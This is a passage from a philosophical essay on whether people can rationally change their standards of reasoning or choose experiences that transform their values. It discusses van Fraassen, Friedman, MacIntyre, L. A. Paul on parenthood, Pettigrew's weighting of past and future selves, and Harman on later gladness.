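McMullin doubts that scientists face the kind of choice van Fraassen describes. In a 2007 passage quoted by Kindi, he says that nothing in the story of Galileo's mechanics suggests a moment when the next step seemed so absurd that it blocked progress. Galileo moved in small steps, getting experimental results and working out the mathematics, and he never had a clear choice between two finished alternatives.

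Van Fraassen replied that he had never asked whether the contemporaries of Copernicus or Galileo felt the despair he had described, and he called the description a "literary conceit". He said the problem comes from the logical relationship between the old theory and the new one, which the people involved may not have understood. Kindi points out that van Fraassen had earlier presented the emotion as something found in experience. Van Fraassen's reply keeps the logical problem, but if Galileo had a reason for each step, he did not need an emotion to move from the old theory to the new one.

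Small steps can also lead people astray, as happened to the scientist who moved from a weight of 0.70 to 0.30 in forty steps. But she checked only that each step did little harm, whereas Galileo's steps, on McMullin's account, produced results that other people could examine.

### How a theory becomes a live option

In *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), Friedman distinguishes retrospective from prospective rationality. A change is retrospectively rational if people who have adopted the new framework can show that it improves on the old one. It is prospectively rational if people who still hold the old framework can have reason to adopt the new one. Friedman thinks retrospective rationality is fairly easy to establish, but that Kuhn's appeal to shared values does not establish prospective rationality.

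Kindi sets out his three objections to that appeal:

- Kuhn's own historical work makes it doubtful that scientists share the same values before and after a revolution.
- Even if they do, they have no way to judge how well a theory satisfies those values that is independent of both paradigms.
- Even if they had one, it would still be open to doubt whether a fixed list of values captures a rationality that is the same for all people at all times.

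Friedman accepts that science has become better at solving the puzzles Kuhn describes, but he thinks this shows only that scientists have found efficient means to an end. He wants to know whether people on opposite sides of a revolution can settle their differences using principles of reasoning that both accept. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas calls this kind of reasoning communicative rationality.

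A wholesale change of standards is difficult to justify in advance because some parts of a theory make it possible to state and test the others. In Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and Newton needed calculus, then new, to express acceleration as a rate of change. Einstein's theory of gravity uses a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the nineteenth century. An experiment can test a law within such a framework, but the philosopher Michael Friedman argues that during a revolution scientists have no agreed framework within which to test the framework itself.

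He answers that new frameworks grow out of old ones. Aristotle had taught that heavy bodies naturally move in straight lines towards the centre of the universe, and heavenly bodies in circles around it. Galileo gave up Aristotle's ordered universe but kept a form of natural motion. He analysed the path of a projectile as a combination of acceleration towards the centre of the earth and steady motion at a constant distance from the centre. This steady motion is circular, but over 100 metres a circle the size of the earth departs from a straight line by less than a millimetre, so Galileo could treat it as straight. In the physics that followed, natural motion was exactly straight.

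Friedman also thinks philosophy plays a part in these changes. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that measurements could show which geometry applies to space. Henri Poincaré thought measurements were too rough to settle this, so scientists had to choose a geometry by convention. He favoured Euclid's because it was simpler. Einstein drew on Poincaré's idea of convention in his early work on relativity, but followed Helmholtz when he considered the geometry of a spinning disk.

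According to special relativity, a moving measuring rod is shorter in the direction of its motion. Rods placed end to end around the rim of the disk therefore shrink, while rods placed across it do not. If the rim moves at 0.6 of the speed of light, the rods on it shrink to 0.8 of their length, so more of them fit. The measured circumference is then 3.93 diameters instead of Euclid's 3.14. If geometry is a convention, one can keep Euclid's and say that the rods are distorted. But if we learn the geometry from rods, as Helmholtz thought, the geometry of the disk is not Euclid's.

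Friedman concludes that this philosophical debate helped make relativity a reasonable option even for people who still held the old framework. Philosophy's role, he writes, lies "not so much in justifying or securing a new paradigm" as in making it rational to consider one seriously. A physicist could therefore have had good reason in advance to study relativity while still expecting it to fail.

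Kindi thinks Friedman answers a different question from the one Kuhn raised. Friedman assumes that revolutions are rational and asks how that is possible, while Kuhn's critics wanted someone to show that they are rational. She also asks why the new possibilities have to come from philosophy, since they could come from other disciplines or from the sciences themselves. Philosophers may even take their ideas from the new science. Friedman has written that Moritz Schlick, an early philosophical supporter of Einstein, believed relativity required entirely new philosophical principles. If philosophers adopt principles because a new theory needs them, their approval of the theory is just another case of later endorsement.

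Helmholtz and Poincaré are better evidence for Friedman, because they worked out their views of geometry before Einstein used them. But a historian can pick out their debate as the important one more easily than a physicist at the time could, because the physicist could not know which philosophical ideas would turn out to be useful.

### Failing by one's own standards

MacIntyre's *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (1977) opens with examples from ordinary life, such as a man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him highly until his employers suddenly fire him. He loses a belief about his colleagues and some of his trust in his ability to judge people. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis.

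In the essay, as quoted in David Corfield's *More about MacIntyre*, MacIntyre says that such a crisis ends when the person finds a new account of what happened that explains both how he could sensibly have held his old beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly. This resembles van Fraassen's requirement that a new theory explain the old one's success, but MacIntyre also requires it to explain the failure. Even then, he thinks we can claim only "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far". Our ideas about what makes an account the best may change too.

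In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre applies this to traditions, communities of enquiry that hand down their own standards for judging what is true and good. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, says that to resolve a crisis, a tradition's members have to solve the problems that caused it, explain why their earlier views were open to that kind of failure, and show how the solution and the explanation fit into the tradition's longer history.

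Sometimes a tradition fails by its own standards and its members cannot repair it with their own resources, but they can see that a rival tradition offers both a solution and an explanation of the failure. The tradition has then suffered rational defeat, and MacIntyre holds that its members should admit that the rival is superior, which they can do by the standards they already have. The solution no longer has to continue the tradition's own history, because it comes from outside.

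To recognise this, people have to understand the rival tradition well. Corfield reports that MacIntyre uses Ireland in 1700 to show how hard that can be. Irish speakers called one place Doire Colmcille, St Columba's oak grove, while the English settlers called it Londonderry, a name that presupposed their right to be there. Someone who belonged to both communities would know two conceptions of justice and have no neutral position from which to compare them.

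A common language would not be enough to settle such a dispute. Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, imagines a Chinese mathematician in 1600 who must choose between the mathematics of his own classics and Euclid's. Today we could translate both into set theory, but Corfield points out that this would let us check only whether a proof is correct, not whether the result was worth proving.

The thermometer's correction of touch meets MacIntyre's conditions. Touch failed by its own standard when the same water felt different to each hand, and we can explain the failure, since how warm water feels to a hand depends on what the hand was in before. The conditions don't help the scientist who gives accuracy a weight of 0.7, whose standard never contradicts itself in this way.

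Critics have asked where the conditions get their authority. If they apply to every tradition, they look like the neutral standard that MacIntyre says nobody has. If they belong only to his own tradition, that of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, people in other traditions can ignore them, and the threat of relativism returns. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that this objection is mistaken, and defends MacIntyre's attempt to reject relativism while holding that standards belong to traditions.

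One reply to the objection separates MacIntyre's theory from the reasoning it describes. Suppose a woman's tradition forbids contradictions, and she finds one at its centre that nobody can remove. She can recognise this as a failure without MacIntyre's theory, and she can judge a rival's explanation of it by the standards she already uses for other explanations. Her reasons do not come from the rival, though they are not neutral either, because another tradition might lack the standards they depend on. This reply works only when people's standards let them see the failure. A community that can explain away every apparent failure will never meet the conditions for defeat.

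### What can people check beforehand?

Someone with the old standard can check part of each requirement before she changes.

| Requirement | What she can check beforehand | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The new view explains the old one's success (van Fraassen) | Whether it reproduces results she accepts | Whether its interpretation of those results is right |
| The new view is a live option (Friedman) | Whether it develops ideas she already understands | Whether it will succeed |
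| The old view has failed by its own standards (MacIntyre) | Whether it has failed, and whether attempts to repair it have worked so far | Whether a later repair would work |
| A rival explains the failure (MacIntyre) | Whether the explanation is good by her present standards | Whether those standards of explanation are right |

If she can check all this, she must be able to understand the new view better than van Fraassen suggests. His account fits best where people must learn new concepts before they can understand what the new view claims. They can do much of that learning without accepting the view, as Jones does when he imagines the world of a poem he thinks false.

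Deciding when to stop trying to repair the old view is harder. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They suspected that an unknown planet was disturbing it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit did not fit the theory either, so they looked for another planet near the sun, but there was none. Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy. Before then, the success with Neptune gave astronomers a good reason to keep searching, and they had no standard for recognizing that this case was different.

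Judging a change of standards afterwards does not always settle whether it was justified. Lutz describes MacIntyre's history of Catholic philosophy, in which John Duns Scotus and William of Ockham displaced much of Aquinas's thought from the late thirteenth century onwards. The tradition's leading thinkers considered these changes improvements, and for centuries their successors worked on the questions Scotus and Ockham had framed. MacIntyre, who follows Aquinas, thinks the changes harmed the tradition. When Pope Leo XIII called for a return to Aquinas in 1879, Catholic philosophers had to relearn a way of thinking that few had studied closely, and the standards they had grown up with came from the change they now had to judge.

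## Can you rationally choose an experience that will change your values?

People sometimes know in advance that a choice will change the values by which they later judge it. Someone deciding whether to have a first child, for example, may expect to care about different things once the child is born. People usually try to make such choices by imagining what each future would be like for them and picking the one they would prefer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that choosing this way isn't rational, because people can't know beforehand what the experience will be like and because their values will change. A scientist choosing between standards of reasoning can avoid most of the problem of not knowing, but not the problem of changing values.

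### Vampires and parents

Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014) starts with a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires and say it is fabulous. When you ask for details, they reply that a mere human can't understand what it is like.

People who have never had a child are in a similar position, according to Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour vision, but she doesn't know what it is like to see red until she leaves. The first half of Paul's argument goes as follows:

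1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least a rough value for each important outcome.
2. People deciding whether to have a child usually value each outcome largely by what it would be like for them.
3. They can learn what a radically new kind of experience is like only by having it.
4. Having a first child is an experience of this kind.
5. So nobody can give parenthood even a rough value on this basis before becoming a parent.
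6. So nobody can rationally choose to have a first child, or to remain childless, on this basis.

This differs from ordinary uncertainty. A gambler knows what £100 is worth to her but not whether she will win it, while someone could be sure of becoming a vampire and still not know what that would be worth to her. Paul therefore thinks rules for choosing under ignorance don't help. For example, a diner who wants to avoid the worst outcome can use Maximin to order steak instead of an unusual seafood dish, because she has eaten bad seafood before. She can't use it to decide whether to try Vegemite, the Australian spread, if she has never tasted anything like it.

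The argument leaves people free to choose on some other basis, such as needing an heir. They could also ignore their own feelings and go by research on other parents. The studies Paul cites have mixed results, but many found that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives, on average, than people without children. She thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who had always expected a child to make her happy to decide against having one solely because of such research.

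The second half of the argument concerns values:

1. Having a child can replace a person's core preferences.
2. Someone who now prefers to remain childless may strongly prefer being a parent once she is one.
3. Having a child can then have a low expected utility by her present utility function and a high one by her later function.
4. She cannot find out which function to use by calculating expected utility, because the calculation already requires one.

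Either problem can occur without the other. A first taste of Vegemite is a new experience, but it rarely changes anyone's core preferences. In her talk, Paul describes the opposite case, in which a woman who thinks of herself as essentially child-free learns that she would rate her life far more highly as a parent. We can suppose that all the research and everyone she asks agree on this. She knows how her future self would value parenthood, but she still has to decide whether to become that person. If she simply maximises utility, she must give up a self she values and become someone she doesn't want to be.

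### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described the problem of changing values in a 2006 paper on big decisions. Chang (2015) retells her story in *Transformative Choices* of a man who doesn't want to become the "boring type" who has children. He has children anyway, becomes as boring as he predicted, and is happy. Ullmann-Margalit argues that a choice like this replaces the beliefs and desires that a person's reasons depend on, so what was rational for him before may not be rational afterwards. She concludes that he can only make a leap of faith.

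She also gave more practical advice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*. People can act reasonably, even if not rationally, by making the change more gradual and keeping a way back, as when a couple lives together before marrying. This is sensible, but a way back is useful only while a person would still want to take it. The scientist who lowered her weight on accuracy in forty small steps could have reversed any of them, but by the end her new weights gave her no reason to.

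Ullmann-Margalit applied her view to standards of reasoning too, writing that we choose our most basic canons of morality, logic and rationality "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". That may be true, but many standards are not basic. The doctors who stopped relying on simple counts of recoveries, for instance, had a reason to change their method.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is for a person who can't judge what being a parent would be like to ask instead whether she wants to find out, and to discover who she would become. She can rationally choose to have a child if she values this discovery for its own sake, whether the experience turns out well or badly, and can rationally decline if she would rather keep the life she knows.

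The proposal in *Transformative Experience* "found little favor", according to Villiger (2024). One objection relies on Paul's own claim that the unknown value of what parenthood is like might outweigh everything a person does know about it. If so, it might also outweigh the value of discovery. Suppose discovery is worth 5 to someone, while what parenthood is like might be worth anything from −100 to 100. Knowing that discovery is worth 5 hardly helps her decide.

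The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative experiences, since she would discover something either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Agnes Callard's objection that the proposal provides no way to value one discovery more than another. Another objection is that someone who has a child to find out what it is like seems to forget about the child. Paul might reply that this objection is moral and applies equally to any self-interested reason for having children. Chang finds it odd to treat the choice as one about gaining knowledge, when prospective parents are deciding whether to bring someone into the world.

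Curiosity is an even worse guide to standards of reasoning. A scientist who wanted to know what it was like to think differently would have as much reason to adopt a worse standard as a better one.

### Can people know enough beforehand?

Many critics deny that parenthood is as unknowable as Paul claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that people get some evidence about what parenthood is like from caring for a much younger sibling or watching a close friend become a parent. Paul replies that if Harman's experiences were similar enough to parenthood, becoming a parent was not transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's argument but narrows its scope, since parenthood may then be transformative for fewer people than Paul suggested.

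Amy Kind thinks the difference between ordinary and transformative experiences is one of degree. Most people can imagine babysitting for the first time, and someone with a good imagination can work up gradually from there to imagining being a parent. This is less convincing for experiences such as gaining a new sense, where there is little to work up from. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli that gives Kind some support. It found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. That counts against a sharp division between the two kinds of experience, although it doesn't show that people predict their feelings about either kind well.

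#### Treating one's future values as an unknown fact

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, grants that people may not know how much they will value parenthood, but he treats this as uncertainty about an ordinary fact. Suppose a survey of people like her finds that 70% of parents give parenthood a high utility and 30% a low one. If she has no other evidence, she can have a credence of 0.7 that she would give it a high one too. Let the high utility be 10, the low one −10, and the utility of remaining childless 3. The expected utility of having a child is then:

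0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

This is more than 3, so she should have a child, although she still doesn't know what it will be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa make the same point with a mystery box (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they can't describe, which is reason enough to look. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa 2015) adds that a new experience is usually similar enough to familiar ones for people to form credences about how much they would like it.

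Paul objects that someone who decides based on other people's reports is not choosing authentically, because she isn't consulting her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that she is using the reports to find out about herself. If she learned that the people who gave them had completely different values from hers in every other part of life, she would stop relying on their reports. This seems right, and it distinguishes her from someone who just does what the majority does.

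Sarah Moss defends Paul in another way, by asking whether the survey figures apply to the person deciding. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is one half. Similarly, a prospective parent may be unable to rule out that she belongs to a group whose experience is unusual. She would then not know how likely she was to value being a parent, even with plenty of data.

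This undermines Pettigrew's calculation only if people must know the probabilities they act on, and supporting evidence is not enough. Pettigrew discusses Moss's defence of this requirement in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (2017). The requirement seems too strict. A patient choosing a medicine can seldom rule out that she belongs to an unstudied group that reacts badly to it, but she can still reasonably rely on the best available trial.

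### Does standard theory already have an answer?

Chang argues that neither half of Paul's argument threatens standard theories of rational choice. One of her examples is Mike May, who regained partial sight in 1999 after 43 years of blindness. Even if he could not know what seeing would be like, he could know it would make him less dependent on others in everyday tasks. Chang thinks facts like this matter more to the choice than how the experience feels. She also thinks prospective parents can give parenthood a rough value, since they know it isn't as bad as being boiled in hot oil.

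Such a rough value won't settle many decisions, because the prospective parent wants to compare having a child with a pleasant childless life. Facts about what parenthood involves can narrow the range, but Villiger defends Paul's claim that the unknown part of the value could always outweigh the known part. Chang's view is more convincing when someone knows of large practical benefits, while Paul's is more convincing when the choice would otherwise be close.

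Chang says that standard theory already has a default answer, which is to choose by your present preferences after taking into account how they are likely to change. Suppose a man dreads having children but learns that most men like him become delighted fathers. He might then want to take the risk. But if he thinks such fathers are deluding themselves, and he hates self-delusion, he might become even more determined to remain childless. Other answers are to use the preferences he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, to put off the choice, or to combine his present and future values by some rule. Chang thinks the real challenge to standard theory comes from a different kind of choice, in which committing to an option creates a new reason for it.

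She is right that the theory gives an answer once someone has picked a utility function. But choosing by present preferences would protect bad values from change just as well as good ones. The same was true of Schoenfield's pill for changing standards of reasoning.

### Planning for possibilities you cannot describe

Pettigrew's method works best when a person can list the possibilities and is unsure only which one will occur. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) say that a transformative experience also reveals possibilities the person had never considered. They call this awareness growth. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness she had not known about, in which she can still function reasonably well. She might also discover that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company,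 a connection that had never occurred to her.

Steele and Stefánsson agree with Paul that this is a radical change in what someone can know, but they don't think it makes rational choice impossible. A person who expects such surprises can add a catch-all to her list, an event that covers everything she can't yet describe. To give it a value, she asks how she would judge it if she were more aware but otherwise had the same beliefs and preferences. She may not know the answer, but she can take an average:

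v(catch-all) = Σ P(vᵢ) × vᵢ(catch-all)

Each vᵢ is a way that her more aware self might value outcomes, and P(vᵢ) is her credence that she would value them that way. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that she would give the surprises of parenthood a value of 10, and 0.4 that she would give them −40. Their expected value is then 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40, or −10. Suppose also that she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.2 and expects no surprises if she remains childless.

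| Choice | Value if events are ones she can describe (0.8) | Value if the catch-all occurs (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 8 | −10 | 4.4 |
| Remain childless | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She should remain childless, although having a child is better by 8 to 5 if nothing unforeseen happens. Steele and Stefánsson say that these preferences are consistent, and that other people can infer from them how bad she expects the surprises to be.

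The authors suggest that people can base the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 on observing others who are like them but more experienced, and on similar decisions in the past. Someone who has changed careers before, for example, may have found that the surprises were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. This is weak evidence for precise numbers, but an estimate based on it is better than none.

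The method is less useful when an experience changes a person's basic values as well as her awareness. Steele and Stefánsson say she should then defer only to future versions of herself who are more enlightened. But two people who disagree about the new values will also disagree about which future self is more enlightened. A scientist who now gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 will not think a future self who gives it 0.3 is more enlightened, but a colleague who already gives it 0.3 will.

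### What can you learn from people who have already changed?

People with serious health conditions, from paraplegia to kidney failure, consistently rate their wellbeing higher than healthy people who imagine living with the same condition. Villiger quotes this finding from Carel and colleagues, who regard illness as a transformative experience. Healthy people may not know what these conditions are like, in which case they should correct their estimates. Or patients may have come to care less about what they have lost. Their ratings could then be accurate for them, while a healthy person would still have good reason, by her present values, to fear the illness as much as before.

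Testimony is therefore more useful for learning facts than for judging whether a change was worth making. A parent can say how much sleep she lost, and a listener can use that information even if their values differ. Her approval of the change is harder to interpret. Suppose your credence that becoming a vampire would be an improvement is 0.5, and that 95% of vampires would approve of the change if it was an improvement. If 95% would also approve if it was a change for the worse, a vampire's approval should leave your credence at 0.5. If only 60% would approve of a change for the worse, your credence should rise to about 0.61.

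In the discussion after Paul's talk, Molly Crockett mentioned evidence from psychology that people come to prefer the things they have chosen. Approval is therefore likely even after a poor choice, so it is weaker evidence that the choice was good. Regret can be more informative. With the figures of 95% and 60%, learning that a vampire regretted the change would lower your credence from 0.5 to about 0.11. Someone who has changed and then changed back can describe both lives, but she too judges them by the values she ended up with.

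### From experiences to standards of reasoning

A standard of reasoning is usually easier to examine beforehand than parenthood is. The scientist can apply the proposed weights to theories P and Q and see that she would choose Q. She can do the same with past theories whose later history she knows. She can do both without adopting the new weights, just as a lawyer can work out what a foreign law requires without being subject to it.

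She may still be unable to foresee everything. Scientists have to use judgement to decide how simple a theory is, and they might need practice with a new standard before they could tell how it applied to a difficult case. The new standard might also lead her to look for kinds of theory that nobody has yet described. Steele and Stefánsson's catch-all is a way to allow for what she can't foresee.

Changed values are as serious a problem when choosing standards of reasoning as when choosing whether to become a parent. The scientist already knows that moving from P to Q is a loss by her present weights and a gain by the new ones, so learning more about what she would choose won't settle which weights to use. The child-free woman in Paul's talk is in the same position once she has heard from every parent she knows. Van Fraassen raised the same difficulty about scientific revolutions.

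#### Ideological and religious conversion

Changes of ideology and religion test this comparison well because they often change how people reason as well as what they want. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he asks his wife to consider him to have ceased to exist if that happens. He grew up among aristocrats and presumably knows quite well how they think. He fears the change in his values, and knowing more about his future outlook would not remove that fear.

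Religious conversion is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Saul, who became the apostle Paul after his experience on the road to Damascus and completely changed the way he lived. An outsider can learn which texts and authorities a believer relies on and work out what follows from them. But if the believer also counts a religious experience as evidence, an outsider who has never had one may not be able to tell how convincing it would be. In that case, what the experience feels like can matter a great deal. By contrast, anyone can apply the weights for accuracy and scope to the same scores.

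The encyclopedia adds that when ideological differences are very large, people can no longer adopt each other's perspective. But they may still be able to predict what their opponents will conclude from a piece of evidence. If so, they can test the opposing standard on cases, even if they can't imagine finding it attractive.

Pascal's Wager raises the problem of changed values even for someone who knows what conversion would be worth. Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Rebecca Chan replies that faith would turn a nonbeliever into a different person, so the nonbeliever would not benefit from the believer's happiness. This matters less for a scientist who changes her weights, since she will still be much the same person. But she has another reason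 to discount her later approval. She wants a good theory, and being satisfied with Q would not make it one. A prospective parent's later happiness does count, because being happy with her life is part of what she hopes to gain.

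## Whose values should count when a choice changes them?

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child. She now values having one at 3 and remaining childless at 6. As a parent, she would value having the child at 9. If she remained childless, she would still value that at 6. If she knows all this, she avoids the difficulty L. A. Paul raised about not knowing what parenthood is like, but she still has to decide whether to count having a child as 3 or 9.

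Philosophers have proposed at least five rules for someone whose choice will change her values. She could go by her present values, the values she will have afterwards, her preferences about which values to have, or a single set of values that is correct for everyone. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, defends a fifth, which is to use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

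### Present values or later values

By her present values she should remain childless, since 6 is more than 3. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, attribute this rule to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who thinks a person should even block her future self's wishes if they are the opposite of her present ones. One argument for the rule is that rational choice is a matter of choosing good means to the ends one has, and a parent's ends are not yet hers. Another is that present values can already allow for future ones. A man who learns that he will want to go fishing when he retires may start saving for it, and counting his future wish separately would then count it twice. But as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, he might instead resent his future self for wanting to fish, and save less to thwart him.

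If she goes by the values she will have afterwards, she should have the child, since 9 is more than 6. Going by later values works well for tastes. Pettigrew describes ordering ice cream on a Monday, when he likes lemon sorbet best, for delivery on a Friday, when he always prefers chocolate. He should order the chocolate, because his wish to enjoy his ice cream stays the same and only the flavor he likes best changes.

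Deeper values are harder to treat this way. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. Police work would make her value conformity much more, and it would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. The rule requires her to join the police, however much she would change and however small the gain. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give it up for such a small gain. Applied to standards of reasoning, the rule would favour whichever standard is easiest to satisfy.

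Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would wish she were single if she married, and wish she were married if she stayed single. He argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it should count. Suppose that as a wife she would value marriage at 7 and single life at 8, and that as a single woman she would value single life at 4 and marriage at 5. On his view the 8 and the 5 are irrelevant, because each is her rating of a life she would not be leading. Comparing the 7 with the 4 favours marriage, even though she would regret it.

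### Preferences about values, or one true set

People sometimes wish they had different values. Someone may prefer to remain childless but also wish she wanted children. Under the third rule, she should follow this second, higher-order preference. Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed a similar rule in her paper on big decisions.

Pettigrew objects, first, that higher-order preferences can change along with the others. A woman who is now content to prefer a childless life may later be equally content to prefer being a parent. In that case, she has to choose between her present and future higher-order preferences. The second objection is that when the two levels conflict, a person could remove the conflict by changing either one. A man who likes thrillers and wishes he liked Virginia Woolf could learn to like Woolf, or he could decide that the wish is snobbish and drop it. Pettigrew sees no general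 reason to favor the higher-order preference.

The fourth rule assumes that some values are objectively correct, and treats a person's values as her best estimate of them. Suppose the woman thinks that the true value of having a child is either 1 or 11. If her credence in 11 is 0.2, her estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11, or 3. If parenthood raised that credence to 0.8, her estimate would be 9. Her values would have changed only because her opinion about a fact had changed, so she can ask whether the later opinion is likely to be better informed. She should raise her estimate now if she thinks parents learn something about the value of children, but not if she thinks they are merely infatuated.

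This rule would solve the problem if such facts existed, but it needs very many of them. Pettigrew accepts that the destruction of the world is objectively worse than a scratched finger, but he finds it implausible that there is also a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times. The present self makes the decision, but on behalf of all of them, much as a chief executive decides for a company. The value she should give to an outcome is therefore an average of the values they give it:

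V(s) = w₁ × U₁(s) + w₂ × U₂(s) + … + wₙ × Uₙ(s)

Here s is a complete way her life might go, U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) are the values her selves at different times in that life give to it, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one. If she is unsure which life an option would lead to, she calculates expected utility in the ordinary way, using these weighted averages as the utilities and her present credences as the probabilities.

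Only the selves who exist in a life help determine its value. Like Bykvist, Pettigrew ignores what a parent would think of the childless life she did not lead.

In the example, if the present self has weight w and the later self has weight 1 − w, having a child is worth 3w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 6w. Remaining childless is worth 6 whatever the weights, because the present self and the later childless self both value it at 6.

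| Weight on the present self | Having a child | Remaining childless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 6 |

The first row matches the result of the rule of present values, and the last row matches that of the rule of later values. The options tie at a weight of 0.5, and a small change in the weight either way determines which one ranks higher.

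Giving weight to past selves can also change which option scores higher. Suppose that for years she valued having a child at 9 and remaining childless at 3. With weights of 0.2 on this past self, 0.5 on the present one and 0.3 on the later one, having a child scores 6 and remaining childless scores 5.4. Pettigrew thinks she may owe her past self some weight if she now benefits from that self's sacrifices, such as years of saving for a family.

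### By what standard should she set the weights?

Pettigrew thinks that rationality alone puts few limits on the weights, but that some weights are more reasonable than others. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), he says a person normally has to give each of her selves some weight, though none to one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may have to give more to the selves the decision will affect most. She can also favour selves who resemble her present one, but doesn't have to. Derek Parfit had argued that a person may care less about a future self with whom she will share fewer memories, beliefs and aims.

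Favouring similar selves biases the decision towards the old values. The more a choice would set someone's new values against her old ones, the less weight she would give to her later approval of it. This may protect her from being changed into a stranger, but it would also protect any bad values she already has.

Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, shows that other considerations can conflict with the principle of giving more weight to selves similar to one's present self. Fernando can commit a tenth of his future pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The principle favours the commitment. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. In her case the principle favours the portraits, although her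 later values seem morally better. Pettigrew's theory can give extra weight to better values, but Burri concludes that it then offers limited guidance, because so much depends on considerations outside the formula.

The weights may also change with the values. Suppose the woman always gives 0.6 to whichever self she is at the time. Before the decision, having a child scores 5.4 and remaining childless scores 6, so she should remain childless. If she has a child anyway, her values as a parent get the 0.6. Having the child then scores 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 9, or 6.6, and she will think she chose well. The original problem returns because the life each self prefers scores higher under that self's weights.

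Pettigrew replies that someone who decides for a group must give the other members' interests fair weight, but need not ask what weights they would have used in her place. He thinks the same is true within one person. This prevents an endless series of averages of averages. It also means that the present self sets the weights, including the weight of the new values, by the standards she has now.

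According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the comparison with a group treats a person's future selves as third parties, when the difficulty was how that person could see them as herself.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

A seemingly simpler test is whether the woman would be glad afterwards. People often reason this way, and Harman's (2009) *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* starts with a case where it seems to work. Harman is choosing between writing a paper and seeing a film, realises she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and gets on with the paper.

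She then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad to have had it, but this is a bad reason to conceive now. Harman thinks the later gladness would be reasonable, not a mistake caused by love. A mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still not wish her child out of existence. But her reason for being glad is her love for that child, and the girl does not yet have a child to love.

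The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and will be in no worse a position to judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. Preferences have no single aim. What it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that changes. Harman concludes that later gladness is a good guide only when it indicates that the choice would be best, as it does for working on the paper but not for having a baby at fourteen.

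One could also object that the girl would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love the child she had later. Her future gladness therefore can't make either choice compulsory. But Harman points out that this objection does not explain enough, because someone might still conclude that both choices are reasonable, when having the baby now is not.

Pettigrew goes further and rejects the reasoning even in everyday cases, unless one adds other premises. A parent who is glad she had a child values parenthood more than the childless life she gave up. On Pettigrew's theory, the value she places on that childless life is irrelevant. He instead compares how a parent would value her own life with how a childless person would value hers, and also considers what the present self thinks of both.

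### Nudges that produce their own approval

The same weakness affects a test that governments might use to judge nudges. A nudge presents options in a way that steers people towards one of them without removing the others or making them costly, as when a menu lists healthy food first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew interprets this to mean that the people nudged would approve of it afterwards if they had all the evidence and no irrational habits of thought.

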